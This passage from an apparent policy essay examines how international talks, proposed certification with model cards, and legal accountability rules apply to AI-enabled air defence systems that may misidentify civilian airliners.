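That would not make air defence illegal. France and other states had pressed for a broad definition in 2025, and delegations stressed that including a system does not mean banning it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The December draft also allowed for excluding certain types of system later, and states with many interceptors may well try to use that option.

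The ICRC wants stronger rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A missile is always a military target, whereas a civilian bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon. Missile defence would easily meet this restriction. Firing at an airliner would break the rule because an airliner is never military by nature, but the rule can protect the airliner only if the battery has identified it correctly.

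Russia argues that existing law already applies in full and sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should decide how humans control them. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations and does not require constant human control. These states have a point about the law of attack, where the new text mostly repeats existing duties. Austria replies that national approaches will diverge without common rules, and the American and British policies suggest that they already have.

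For air defence, a new rule on weapon review could add the most. The December draft called for a fresh review when a modification significantly affects how a weapon selects and engages targets. The United States said in September that it could not accept the corresponding paragraph, and Turkey objected to wording taken from Article 36. Ukraine disagreed with them, arguing that reviews are an emerging standard even for states outside the protocol and that modified systems need them too. If developers retrain the software every month, a state that reviews only the first version will soon know fairly little about the version in service.

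### Certification before contract award

ARI proposes that the U.S. Congress require military AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards contracts for them. Makers would have to show that their systems meet standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. Each certified system would come with a model card, a standard document that describes its training data and the gaps in them, the conditions in which testers have validated it, and its known failures. The card would also list uses for which the system is not certified. A commander could find a warning such as "not validated near civil airports" more useful than a heatmap.

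ARI also wants humans to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires to kill. A crew facing twelve slow missiles would have less than that for each. But ARI would exclude time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule if they notify Congress. Much of air defence would therefore not be bound by the five-second rule, so certification is the more important half of the proposal for these systems.

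The obvious objections are cost, delay and secrecy. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, which would have to pay for tests before knowing whether anyone would buy their product. A firm that makes cheap interceptor drones cannot run hundreds of thousands of test flights past airliners. The government could reduce the burden by supplying test ranges and hidden test data, which would also make the results more trustworthy.

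Delay can kill people if an enemy has a new drone and the only system that recognises it is still awaiting a certificate. ARI itself reports that the defence secretary wants the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed". Timing is also a practical problem, because soldiers may have no finished product to test before the contract, and the first retraining after it could make the certificate out of date. It would be more sensible to require a provisional card before the contract, a full one before anyone uses the system in automatic mode, and a revised one for each new version.

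Secrecy is the hardest of the three. A list of known failures would be very useful to an enemy, and companies don't want to reveal their methods to competitors. At the talks in Geneva, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. A classified card would deal with most of this. But the card is more likely to leak if more people can read it, and ARI wants programme managers, operators and Congress to share the same information. If officials have to restrict access, the crew should be the last to lose it.

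Explainability also needs a definition, because few large networks would pass if a person had to be able to follow the model's reasoning, while almost all would pass if a heatmap were enough. A buyer would learn very little from a certificate that required only a heatmap.

### Who can be held responsible?

After a wrongful engagement, the state is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because it is responsible for the acts of its armed forces whether a soldier, hardware or software caused the mistake. In a 1996 settlement at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Iran Air 655, without admitting liability.

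Convicting a person of a war crime for mistakenly shooting down an airliner is difficult. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and an operator who honestly believed he was firing at a missile did not intend to kill passengers. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but this rule is of little help because software cannot commit a crime. Boothby warns that it may be impossible to assign responsibility if nobody can identify what an AI system did wrong.

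Negligence and breaches of orders are easier to prove. In 2023 an Iranian military court convicted ten people over the shooting down of Flight PS752, including the commander of the missile unit. The captain of the USS Gettysburg lost his command without a trial.

Manufacturers have had considerable protection from liability, at least in American courts. Families of the Iran Air victims sued the U.S. government and companies that had helped build Aegis, and in 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed their claims because the ship had been in combat. If courts treat learned classifiers the same way, manufacturers may be the least likely to be held liable for faults in these systems, even though they know the most about them.

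Under the December draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This principle is sound, but it does not settle which human was at fault. To determine that, an inquiry needs records from long before the launch as well as from the last few seconds.

| Possible responsibility | What an inquiry would have to establish | Records it would need |
|---|---|---|
| State | Its forces fired | Launch log, radar data, wreckage |
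| Crew | They had the time and information to stop the shot | A copy of the display, times of each command, radio calls |
| Commander | The mode or sector was unsafe, and the commander had reason to know | Orders, settings, limits from the weapon review |
| Approving official | The official knew of a fault and did not act or warn the crew | Test results, weapon review, dated correspondence |
| Manufacturer | It hid a fault or misdescribed the system | Software version, training data, internal tests |

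Recording only the launch would push the blame towards the crew, because only their actions would be on file. If the records also show who received the test results, the inquiry can ask why nobody passed them on. Records can also clear people. A tactical director whose display never showed the batteries' mode has a much better defence if someone saved the display.

Outsiders may not see the records even if they are kept. The December draft required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. In September the chair shortened the corresponding paragraph to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. An internal inquiry can examine classified software, which a public one usually can't, but it lets the armed force that fired decide what to release.

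Allies could improve access to data by agreeing before a war which data a battery keeps, for how long, in what format, and who may see them if it shoots down another country's aircraft. Data formats delayed the British inquiry into the Tornado, and the two governments were on good enough terms to have agreed on them in peacetime.
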